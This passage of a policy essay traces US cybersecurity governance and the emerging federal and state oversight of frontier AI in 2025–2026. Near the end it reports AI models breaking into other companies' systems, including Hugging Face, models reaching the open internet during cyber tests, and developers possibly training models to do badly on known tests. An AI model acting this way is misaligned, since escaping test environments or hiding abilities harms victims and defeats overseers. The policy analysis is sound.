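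In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data company Palantir. At his hearing on 19 November, Senator Elissa Slotkin asked whether he supported cutting 1,000 people and $385 million from CISA. LoSapio replied that he couldn't comment because he was not inside the agency (Gooding, 2026, *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*). Slotkin's staffing figure was about right, but her budget figure matched the proposed 2027 cut, which Congress had not passed.

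LoSapio compared CISA to the 911 emergency line and promised the committee an analysis of the gaps the cuts had left. He doubted that more money necessarily meant more security, but said he would ask for more if the analysis showed that CISA needed it. He also refused to say who won the 2020 election and denied that the Capitol had been attacked on 6 January 2021.

Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, planned their own holds over the January 6 remarks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, so LoSapio's chances will probably get worse if the Senate hasn't voted by then. Senators have good reason to question a nominee who won't discuss the 2020 election, given why the last confirmed director under Trump lost the job. But each delay leaves the agency with a temporary head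 who can't promise companies or staff that today's plans will outlast the next appointment.

### Rehiring for a smaller agency

In September 2026 CISA was preparing to hire roughly 250 people to rebuild its core teams, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. The next month it published a strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its services and reporting progress, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*. It also picked about 100 vital infrastructure companies for talks about their defences, according to Starks (2026) in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*. Concentrating on 100 companies makes sense for a small staff, but CISA still can't require them to make changes.

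Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told McKay that the hiring would not last because the White House was proposing deeper cuts at the same time. The figures only partly support this. The 2027 request would eliminate 867 positions but still fund 2,865, well above the 2,285 people employed in March, so many of the positions to be cut were already empty. The request would pay for about 2,528 full-time years of work, close to the 2,535 people CISA would have if it added 250 recruits to its March total. CISA seems to be hiring up to the smaller size that the White House wants, which would leave it with some 860 fewer people than in 2024.

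### The closed council

When companies advise the government as a group, the Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires the group to announce its meetings, admit the public, keep public records and have a balanced membership. These rules are sensible for a panel on farm subsidies, but they would be dangerous for power companies discussing a flaw in equipment they all use, because attackers could read the minutes.

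Congress let the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt committees from the act, and in March 2006 the department used this power to set up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. The exemption let each sector's council meet officials privately and at short notice, and choose members for their expertise. A former CISA official explains in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that, contrary to a common belief, the exemption did not block freedom of information requests.

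In March 2025 Secretary Kristi Noem closed the council, under a presidential order to shrink the bureaucracy. DHS said the council had "fulfilled its purpose", according to Friedman (2025), in *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners*. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) also ended its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who led the House's work on cybersecurity, planned to press DHS about the council's closure, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top House cyber lawmaker to press DHS on key infrastructure group's shutdown* (2025).

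The 16 sector councils still existed, but they could no longer give federal officials joint advice without risking a breach of the open-meetings rules. Individual companies could still report threats under the 2015 information-sharing law, and CISA, the Energy Department and the NSA kept their own centres for working with industry. The closure therefore damaged long-term planning more than urgent warnings. It also made companies wary, and Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025) reported industry doubts about whether the new administration would look after sensitive relationships.

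The former CISA official, who worked with the old council for more than a decade, described stagnant membership, advice of uneven quality and barriers to newcomers. The council also dealt with one sector at a time, although a flaw in a cloud service can hit hospitals, pipelines and banks at once. These were good reasons to reform the council, but Noem closed it without a replacement, and industry waited almost 16 months for one.

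### ANCHOR

Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, wanted to repair relations with companies that felt abandoned, according to a source quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. On 1 July 2026 the department established the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. It has councils for single sectors, cross-sector threats, industries outside the sector list, and regions. The secretary exempted it from the advisory committee law, so its meetings are private, though CISA must post the agendas, according to AFCEA.

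The cross-sector councils correct a weakness. A riskier change gives CISA's director approval over every member and the power to remove any of them. A director could use this power to replace people who never attend, or to drop a company that criticises the administration. Members who know this may be less frank, which would make the councils less useful, since they exist to hear what companies think.

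ANCHOR-CI also has the same legal basis as the council it replaced. It will last two years unless the secretary extends it, according to ExecutiveGov. A later secretary could close it with another notice. Companies deciding how much time to give the new councils have already seen the department abandon a 19-year-old one within weeks of a change of government.

### The 2026 strategy and its case against checklists

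The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March, reversed the 2023 strategy's turn towards regulation. It argues that cyber defence should not become "a costly checklist that delays preparedness, action, and response", and promises to streamline rules and make compliance easier. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) calls this shift one of the clearest departures from the Biden approach. The new strategy also dropped a 2023 proposal to stop attackers from renting cloud servers by making providers check who their customers are.

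The White House uses the case against checklists to argue for less regulation in general, but that case applies to only one kind of regulation. TSA's first detailed pipeline rules are good evidence against checklists, since operators asked for hundreds of exceptions. TSA solved that problem by switching to performance-based rules, which are still compulsory.

Some checklists also work. Listing every remote-access system and requiring a second proof of identity are routine checklist items, and they might have kept the attackers out of Colonial Pipeline. A checklist may be the best starting point for a small utility, even if it may add little for a large company with a skilled security team.

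A strategy with fewer rules needs more help and persuasion, most of which would come from CISA. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, written for university technology staff, noted that the administration had not detailed how the reduced agency would meet its responsibilities. The 1998 partnership policy had the same weakness, since the FBI's warning center was badly short of analysts.

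### The National Cyber Director

The National Cyber Director, who works in the White House, is responsible for carrying out the strategy. President George W. Bush had assigned one official there to coordinate cyber policy, and Obama kept the post, but the first Trump administration abolished it in 2018. In response, the Solarium Commission asked for an office established by law, which Congress created in 2021.

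Frazier attributes the office's weakness partly to its design, citing an early analysis by John Costello and Mark Montgomery, who found that the director's influence would depend on having the president's confidence. The office has 85 staff, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by $3 million. The current director, Sean Cairncross, came from political and private management jobs and told senators he had no technical background in cybersecurity. His predecessor Chris Inglis nevertheless endorsed him, and the Senate confirmed him by a wide margin.

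The withdrawn AI order of May 2026 shows the effect of depending on the president. Frazier recounts press reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for the order partly because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, then reportedly talked Trump out of signing it. Sacks had no current role in cyber policy, but he had more influence that day than Cairncross's office, which Congress had created to coordinate that policy.

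Frazier's model for a stronger office is the US Trade Representative. In the 1950s the State Department led trade negotiations, and Congress worried that diplomats were giving up economic interests for foreign policy goals. In 1962 Congress created a special trade negotiator in the president's office, and it gradually added money, staff and legal authority. By the end of the 1970s the representative had "primary responsibility" for trade policy under the law, and was the president's principal trade adviser and the country's chief trade negotiator.

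Frazier wants Congress to use similar words for the cyber director, and to let the office check agencies' rules for conflicts and oversee their cybersecurity spending. The spending power would probably matter most, because a department that ignores advice will still respond to someone who can delay its budget. The new title would do less, because no statute can make a president listen to one adviser over another. Other countries also recognise the trade representative's role because they need somebody to negotiate with, while the cyber director mostly has to persuade colleagues who run their own agencies.

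### What lasted and what didn't

The events of 2025 and 2026 tested each part of the system against an administration that wanted much of it smaller.

| Decision needed to end or weaken it | Part of the system | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The president or secretary alone | Advisory council | Closed in March 2025, replaced in July 2026 |
| The president or secretary alone | Review board | Members dismissed in January 2025 |
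| The president or secretary alone | Staffing and free services | A third of staff gone, six kinds of assessment ended |
| None: the Senate only had to do nothing | Confirmed director | Vacant for almost two years |
| None: Congress only had to do nothing | 2015 information-sharing law | Lapsed twice, then extended for short periods |
| A vote on the annual budget | CISA's funding | Cut by about half of what the White House asked |
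| Repeal of a law | CISA, its directives and subpoenas, and the National Cyber Director | Still in force |

Changes that needed more votes happened less often. However, the administration did not try to repeal the laws in the last row, so we don't know how well Congress would have defended them. Legal powers can also remain in force but have little effect. For example, CISA can still subpoena an internet provider to identify the owner of an exposed machine, but only if it has analysts to find the machine first.

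The White House coordinator and the National Cyber Director had much the same job. The coordinator's post existed by presidential choice and ended in 2018, while the National Cyber Director's office was created by statute and survived the change of administration in 2025, though it had little influence over the AI order.

### Would stronger legal protection have helped?

A statute would have prevented the department from closing the advisory council by notice, but the secretary could still have declined to call meetings or take advice. In January 2025 the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*, without distinguishing the committees that Congress had required. A committee required by law can therefore exist without members. A statute would also have made the council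 harder to improve, since the department might have needed Congress's permission to add the cross-sector groups.

The Solarium Commission's proposed five-year term for the director would not, by itself, have prevented a dismissal or filled a vacancy. Unless the law also limits the reasons for dismissal, a president can fire the director at any time during the term. A rule letting a confirmed director stay until the Senate confirms a successor would have addressed the vacancy more directly, if the president kept the old director on. Protection from dismissal would also make the director less accountable to voters, who could elect a president with a different policy and still have a director who opposes it.

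Funding an agency through fees protects it from the annual budget fight but may not protect its staff, as Citizenship and Immigration Services shows. Applicants' fees pay for nearly all its employees, so neither the funding lapses nor Congress directly reduced their number. The agency still lost about 2,000 of its 22,000 employees in the six months to March 2026, which the Congressional Research Service attributes to actions within the executive branch. That was 9 per cent, against CISA's 28 per cent over the same months, but the agencies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to fees. Fees would also suit CISA badly, because its free services matter most to utilities that couldn't pay for them. A levy on large companies would avoid this problem, but Congress would lose its yearly chance to question the spending, and the companies would expect a say in it.

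If CISA had been an independent commission outside the department, its budget would have stayed out of the immigration dispute and the secretary would not have controlled its councils. But it would still have been subject to politics. The Federal Communications Commission is independent, and it still dropped its telecoms security ruling within a year when its majority changed. Trump also removed a member of the independent transport safety board. CISA has a particular reason to stay close to the president, because it gives orders to other federal departments, and a cabinet secretary can ignore an outside commission more easily than an agency backed by the White House.

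A simpler option is for Congress to make abrupt closures harder without making policy permanent. It could require the department to keep an advisory council or a free service running until a replacement is ready, and to explain the change to the relevant committees beforehand. A new administration could still make the change, but some months later. Such a requirement would have given companies a lawful place to meet officials during the 16 months when they had none.

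## 2023–2026: Federal and state oversight of frontier AI takes shape

Government oversight of frontier AI began with voluntary promises, as cybersecurity policy had in 1998, but officials began compelling companies much sooner. In June 2026, less than three years after the first promises, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order that took its most advanced models off the market. CISA has never had such power over a private company. The department relied on export law for this power because Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI.

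### Company promises and Order 14110

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts, protect the models from theft, and share information about risks. Each company decided how much testing was enough, and none faced a penalty for doing too little. The NIST cybersecurity framework had left companies the same freedom.

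In Executive Order 14110 that October, President Biden required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share their safety test results. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. California later put the same computing threshold in its own law.

Congress had taken ten years after the failed bill of 2012 to create a general duty to report cyber incidents, through CIRCIA. Biden created a reporting duty for AI only months after the companies' promises, but he did so by executive order, which the next president could revoke. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting regulation in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. CIRCIA, a statute, survived the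 change of president, though companies are still waiting for its final rule.

### The federal AI testing center

The Commerce Department had meanwhile opened the AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

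The center made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, under which government scientists would test the companies' models for dangers ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. The announcement soon disappeared from the department's website without explanation, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

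Like CISA, the center depends on companies to grant it access voluntarily. Its job is much easier in one respect, because five agreements cover most of the leading American developers, while CISA would need tens of thousands of agreements to cover the water systems. The center's staff can also examine the product itself, whereas the FBI's warning center of 1998 mostly had to wait for companies to share information. But an agreement to provide access does not settle how much access testers get, or what happens if they find something alarming.

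### How the June 2026 order works

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) recount in *The Next Mythos Moments* that companies with early access warned it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and officials began to consider restrictions. Some favoured strict ones, including Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, who wanted developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must. Figures close to Silicon Valley pushed back, including in the dispute that led Trump to withdraw an order in May, and the order of 2 June set up a voluntary process.

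Suppose a developer has almost finished a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The developer can ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The decision rests on classified tests of the model's cyber abilities, and officials share the results with developers "as appropriate". The developer may therefore not know in advance exactly how capable a model must be to count as covered.

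If the model is covered, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. A bank or a maker of operating systems could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals had one as capable. The White House text places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, rather than before public release as news reports often described, so the public might wait longer.

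The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the federal process. The order also doesn't specify what happens after a bad result, so it would not stop a developer from releasing a model that alarmed the testers.

Trump ruled out using the order to create compulsory licensing, but the clause applies only to "this section" of the order, the one on frontier models. It does not stop an agency from restricting a model under another law, as one agency did within ten days.

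### CISA's tasks and the Treasury's clearinghouse

The order also gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance to protect civilian federal systems, expand services that use AI for defence, and help state governments and infrastructure operators obtain security tools. That help could include giving rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to covered frontier models. CISA issued its directive on faster software updates that same month. Helping a small utility use a frontier model is harder, because somebody at the utility has to check the model's findings and repair the equipment, and CISA had just lost a third of its staff.

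The most ambitious task, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers, went to the Treasury rather than CISA. Suppose three companies use AI to scan the same free program, and each sends the program's volunteer maintainers several hundred possible flaws. Many of the reports will be duplicates and some will be wrong. The clearinghouse is meant to divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which need fixing first and help distribute the repairs. It would start work before an update exists, whereas CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws helps organisations choose among existing updates.

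The administration launched it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. According to the White House (2026), it had already begun to receive and rank flaws, using "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government". So it had no new powers or money, like CISA when Congress created it in 2018, and software makers are still free to ignore its warnings.

GOLD EAGLE, the administration's main defence against AI-assisted hacking, also depends on the 2015 information-sharing law, which protects the companies that contribute. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group suing for records of the programme, reports in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), that a senior official acknowledged that without the law "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Congress had already let the law lapse twice when the administration built the programme on it, and the protections will end on 11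 December unless Congress extends them again.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A company that can't check every user's nationality can obey such an order only by cutting off everyone, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide.

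Commerce first restored Mythos 5 to trusted partners it did not name, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. That month, OpenAI limited its next models to partners the government had vetted. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe this as a government bar on public release, while Protect Democracy describes it as an agreement made at the government's request, with no public order. The difference matters legally because a company can challenge an order in court but has little to challenge if it has agreed to a request. OpenAI released the model, GPT-5.6, on 9 July.

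The EPA and the FCC had also stretched older laws to cover a new danger, and neither policy lasted long enough to change much. By contrast, Anthropic complied with Commerce's controls within hours. The controls ended 18 days later, before a court had much time to consider them. Rozenshtein judged the legal authority "plausible" but the facts unclear.

Export law is a poor fit, however. It covers foreigners' access to technology, but an American criminal can misuse a model just as well. A developer that could verify its users' nationality could comply with Commerce's letter and still serve everyone in the United States. The law also gave Commerce little choice of remedy. TSA could order a pipeline operator to fix its network while continuing to deliver fuel, but Commerce's letter cut off access and left the repairs to negotiation.

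Outsiders can't tell whether the shutdown made anyone safer, because the government published neither its evidence nor its criteria for lifting the controls. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Anthropic worked with the government to strengthen the models' security before they returned. But Anthropic also claimed that the weakness that prompted the order was common in models anyone could download. If that was right, withdrawing two models removed only a small part of the danger.

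The episode also changed what "voluntary" review meant, because a developer deciding whether to submit its next model now knew that the government could shut a model down within a day. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model, and by October the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Some of this cooperation began before the June order, so fear can't explain all of it, but the reviews don't prove that companies cooperate without pressure.

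Pressure of this kind can also make companies secretive. Leicht and Phillips-Robins imagine a developer that discovers dangerous biological abilities in its next model. No federal law requires it to tell the government, and its executives may hesitate to report the discovery if the likely response is a ban. CIRCIA addresses the same fear by preventing regulators from using a company's report against it, but frontier developers have no such federal protection.

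### An unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review process in detail. A White House official told reporters that they had met the 1 August deadline. Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The best-known break-in was at the AI platform Hugging Face in July. CISA's incident-reporting rule and the 2006 national protection plan both missed their deadlines, but the agencies writing them had to consult widely, while the White House consulted only companies it had chosen.

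Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and a larger group, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, went to the White House on 4 August to hear about the final version. The administration did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the June order classified the cyber tests but not the framework. An official replied that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

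Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings. They say it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that could threaten national security, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, restricts its own employees' access and logs every use. Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review together.

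The restriction on employees is unusual and sensible, because a model can do harm inside the company that built it before anyone releases it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that reviews focused on release miss this danger. But the framework gives companies no process, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), for publicly reporting real-world incidents that a model causes before its release, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

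The framework also exempts open models, which anyone can download and run. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering including these models. A review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can't withdraw an open model afterwards. Passing the review would also be harder, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and testers would have to assume that they will. But an American review would not cover foreign developers that publish their models abroad, so extending the framework would mainly restrict American companies.

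### What secrecy costs

The administration has a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a detailed account of what a model can attack would help attackers. These arguments don't justify hiding who is eligible to be a trusted partner, how long a review lasts or which official makes the final decision, because that information wouldn't help a developer cheat on the tests.

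Pipeline operators had a similar complaint about TSA's confidential directive in 2021, but they at least had the text, which compliance officers need to write procedures. Companies that took part in the AI process sent back changes to a draft but were largely "relying on memory" for the contents of the final framework, Axios reported in September.

Smaller developers had not attended the meeting. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, industry representatives worried that companies would not volunteer for a framework they knew too little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the rules for such an important technology were both secret and voluntary. The two want different policies,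 but publishing the terms would address much of both complaints, because it would show whether companies were free to refuse and what they had agreed to.

Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework on 1 September. The government soon released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything of substance blacked out. The secrecy makes the framework nearly impossible to evaluate. After 2014, GAO struggled to find out how many companies used NIST's cybersecurity framework, but anyone could read it and judge whether it was likely to help.

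### The task force

On 29 September Trump met AI executives and asked their companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration did not explain how it would check compliance. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them.

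Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. Accounts differ on who shares the job. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, while Curi described Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, as a co-chair. The members include Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has encouraged some oversight, and David Sacks, who has resisted it. Frazier's complaint about divided authority in cybersecurity seems to apply here too, though a group that includes both camps may at least produce a policy that lasts through their next disagreement.

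Kupor argued that fixed legislation could quickly become obsolete. The Bush administration objected to cybersecurity regulation for the same reason in 2003, and performance-based rules are still the answer to that objection. Kupor and other officials also think outside audits, reported to a company's board, can rival government oversight, because directors who ignore a warning risk trouble under securities law. This could work well for dangers that would ruin the company. But securities law protects investors, and a risk that is small for them can be serious for everyone else. The public has an interest in AI safety mainly because many victims would have no connection to the developer.

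CISA was missing from the public plans for the task force. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the group would coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organisations as well as AI companies. CISA has done that work since 2018, and it runs the new ANCHOR-CI councils through which those organisations advise the government. A month later, experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said that the group could struggle without CISA.

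CISA has little experience testing models, so the omission probably matters less for testing than for protecting organisations from attacks carried out with other people's models. A utility needs to know which flaws to fix this week, and CISA already has a way to tell it. The agency still has some role in AI policy. The June order gives its director a say in which models are covered, and in October CISA and the NSA published security guidance on AI, which is voluntary, like most of what CISA offers companies.

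### Pressure on the testing center

The testing center was losing staff and independence while the administration gave AI more attention. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director and fired them within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The FBI's warning center had similar staffing problems in its first three years.

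The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

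Supporters of the move think it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since an ignored office with $10 million can't do much, and the National Cyber Director's experience suggests that influence in Washington depends on access to the president. OpenAI, one of the companies the center tests, had also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

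Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry, or alter them for political reasons. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the fear is plausible. Trump fired CISA's first director for publicly contradicting him about the 2020 election, and a tester may have to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous. Regularly publishing the center's results, with sensitive details removed, would be a useful safeguard because outsiders could notice when an unwelcome finding was missing. The center has stopped publishing, so it can't easily show that its work is still independent.

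Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommended that the center host voluntary reviews because it has more AI expertise than any other part of the government and a cooperative relationship with developers. If it lacks capacity in a crisis, they expect intelligence and military agencies to take over. Those agencies know a lot about hacking, but they tend to be secretive and have traditionally had little role in regulating American companies. The June order had already moved in this direction by letting the NSA's director decide which models are covered.

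### Dividing AI regulation among agencies

Kupor told Curi that the task force might recommend dividing AI regulation among existing agencies. Each agency would oversee AI in the industry it knows, so banking regulators would handle automated lending, for example, and health regulators would handle diagnostic software. The United States regulates cybersecurity this way, which left electricity with binding standards and water with almost none. For AI, this approach would also leave developers without a regulator, unless one agency were responsible for examining the general-purpose models that banks and hospitals both use.

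### State laws on frontier AI

Congress rejected general cybersecurity standards in 2012, and no state set its own for power grids or pipelines. States moved first on frontier AI, however. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

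| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million after that |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No |

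Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it also requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The California and New York laws require a developer to write, publish and follow its own framework, but they don't set a level of safety. These documents resemble the target profiles that companies write under the NIST framework, and they have the same weakness, since a developer can comply by promising little. Unlike NIST profiles, which are private and optional, they are public and compulsory. A rival, a journalist or a worried employee can compare what a developer promised with what it did, and the state can fine it for falling short.

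The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would be 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. It would be negligible to a developer that expected to gain billions by releasing a model a month early. By comparison, NERC can fine an electric utility up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The fines on developers may still have some effect, because an official finding that a company broke its own safety promises could help people who sue it and worry its customers.

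An audit could do more, since it checks a company's claims before something goes wrong. CISA's inspections of chemical plants often found gaps this way, but those plants had to meet federal performance standards. An auditor who can check only whether a developer followed its own framework may approve a weak framework. There may also be too few qualified auditors. Leicht and Phillips-Robins doubt that either the government or outside evaluators are ready to test models at scale, so Illinois was probably wise to wait until 2028 to require audits.

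The different reporting deadlines are a smaller burden than they appear, because a developer can write one report in time for New York and send it to both states. A developer that discovers a serious incident covered by both laws must tell New York within 72 hours and California within 15 days, unless lives are in danger. The overlap would become more burdensome if the states defined an incident differently, as federal agencies do for cyberattacks. California's emergency agency may accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule, but no such rule exists yet.

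### The federal effort to override state laws

AI companies and the Trump administration want a single national policy, and they have tried several times to stop states from writing their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican leaders then tried and failed to put a similar provision in that year's defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

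A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or a federal statute forbids the state law, which is difficult when Congress has passed no frontier AI statute that the law could conflict with. The threat to broadband money may discourage a poorer state from legislating, but it did not stop Illinois from passing the strictest of the three laws seven months later.

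By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a safety law for frontier AI nor one overriding state laws. Leicht and Phillips-Robins had said in July that a major AI bill was unlikely that year. The task force won't report until the new Congress has met, when Democrats will control the Senate.

Companies have a fair argument for a single national rule, because a model is the same product in every state and fifty sets of audits would waste time. Their desire for one also gives Congress leverage. Congress gave up similar leverage in 2015, when it granted companies legal protection without requiring them to meet security standards. It could now offer developers relief from state laws in exchange for federal duties at least as strong as those in New York and Illinois. If it overrode the state laws first and left the federal duties for later, it would remove almost all the binding safety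 rules that frontier developers face, along with the developers' best reason to accept new ones.

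## How AI risk differs from cyber risk

State laws on frontier AI already borrow from cybersecurity by setting deadlines for reporting incidents, much as CIRCIA does, but a rule that suits one field may not suit the other. Oversight is easier in frontier AI because there are far fewer companies to watch. Most other differences make it harder, because the developer may be the source of the harm, the tests are still new, and the technology changes faster than agencies write rules.

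### A few developers instead of 316,244 organisations

CISA estimated that its proposed reporting rule would cover 316,244 organisations, whereas the federal AI testing center reached most of the leading American developers with just five agreements. An agency with 50 experts could assign ten to each of those developers, but under CISA's rule each expert would be responsible for more than 6,000 organisations.

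Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, which argues for binding regulation, points out that the specialised chips frontier models need also come from a handful of firms, including Nvidia and TSMC. A government could therefore use the chip supply to control who trains the largest models.

However, a new AI ability stays limited to a few companies for only a few months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared closed models with open ones, which anyone can download. On cyber tasks, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

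The small number of AI developers makes it much easier to examine a dangerous ability when it first appears, but does little to contain it afterwards. Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to break into a common type of industrial controller. Officials can deal with the one company that runs the model. Between May and August, a model with similar skill may be free to download, and officials will not know who has it.

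### The company that reports may have caused the harm

CIRCIA protects a hospital that reports a ransomware attack because the hospital is a victim. The same protections would have different effects for an AI developer that reports an incident, because the developer may have built the system that did the damage.

The difference between AI and cyber risk is clearest in confidentiality. CISA must hide a hacked hospital's identity when it warns others, but other hospitals lose little because they mainly need to know how the attackers got in. A company deciding whether to keep using an AI model would find a warning nearly useless if it didn't name the faulty model. Mascellino notes that organisations that voluntarily report a cyber incident to CISA can also have the information kept from the public. Giving AI developers the same protection could prevent injured people from learning who was responsible.

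The developer also holds most of the evidence. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, and then searched its records for more. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search was thorough, and it found the four known incidents again, which was a useful check on the method. It found nothing else as severe. But Anthropic was judging the severity of its own model's behaviour, and an outsider could not repeat the work without the records.

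The contrast with cybersecurity is only partial. SolarWinds and Microsoft were victims of hackers, who used the two companies to reach their customers. An AI developer is also a victim if a criminal tricks its model into helping with an attack. A developer with no legal protection has at least as much reason as a hacked hospital to keep quiet about an incident.

Some protection may therefore be worthwhile, but it should be narrower than a hospital's. A law could stop regulators from using the report itself against the developer, while letting courts demand the underlying records and letting officials name the model. Oversight is still harder for AI, because each protection that encourages a developer to report may disadvantage the people its model has hurt.

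### A model can act against its instructions

Cyber defenders normally assume a person is behind an attack. Police can arrest hackers, and governments can impose sanctions on the states that employ them. The threat of arrest or sanctions does not work on an AI system, although it may influence the company that runs it.

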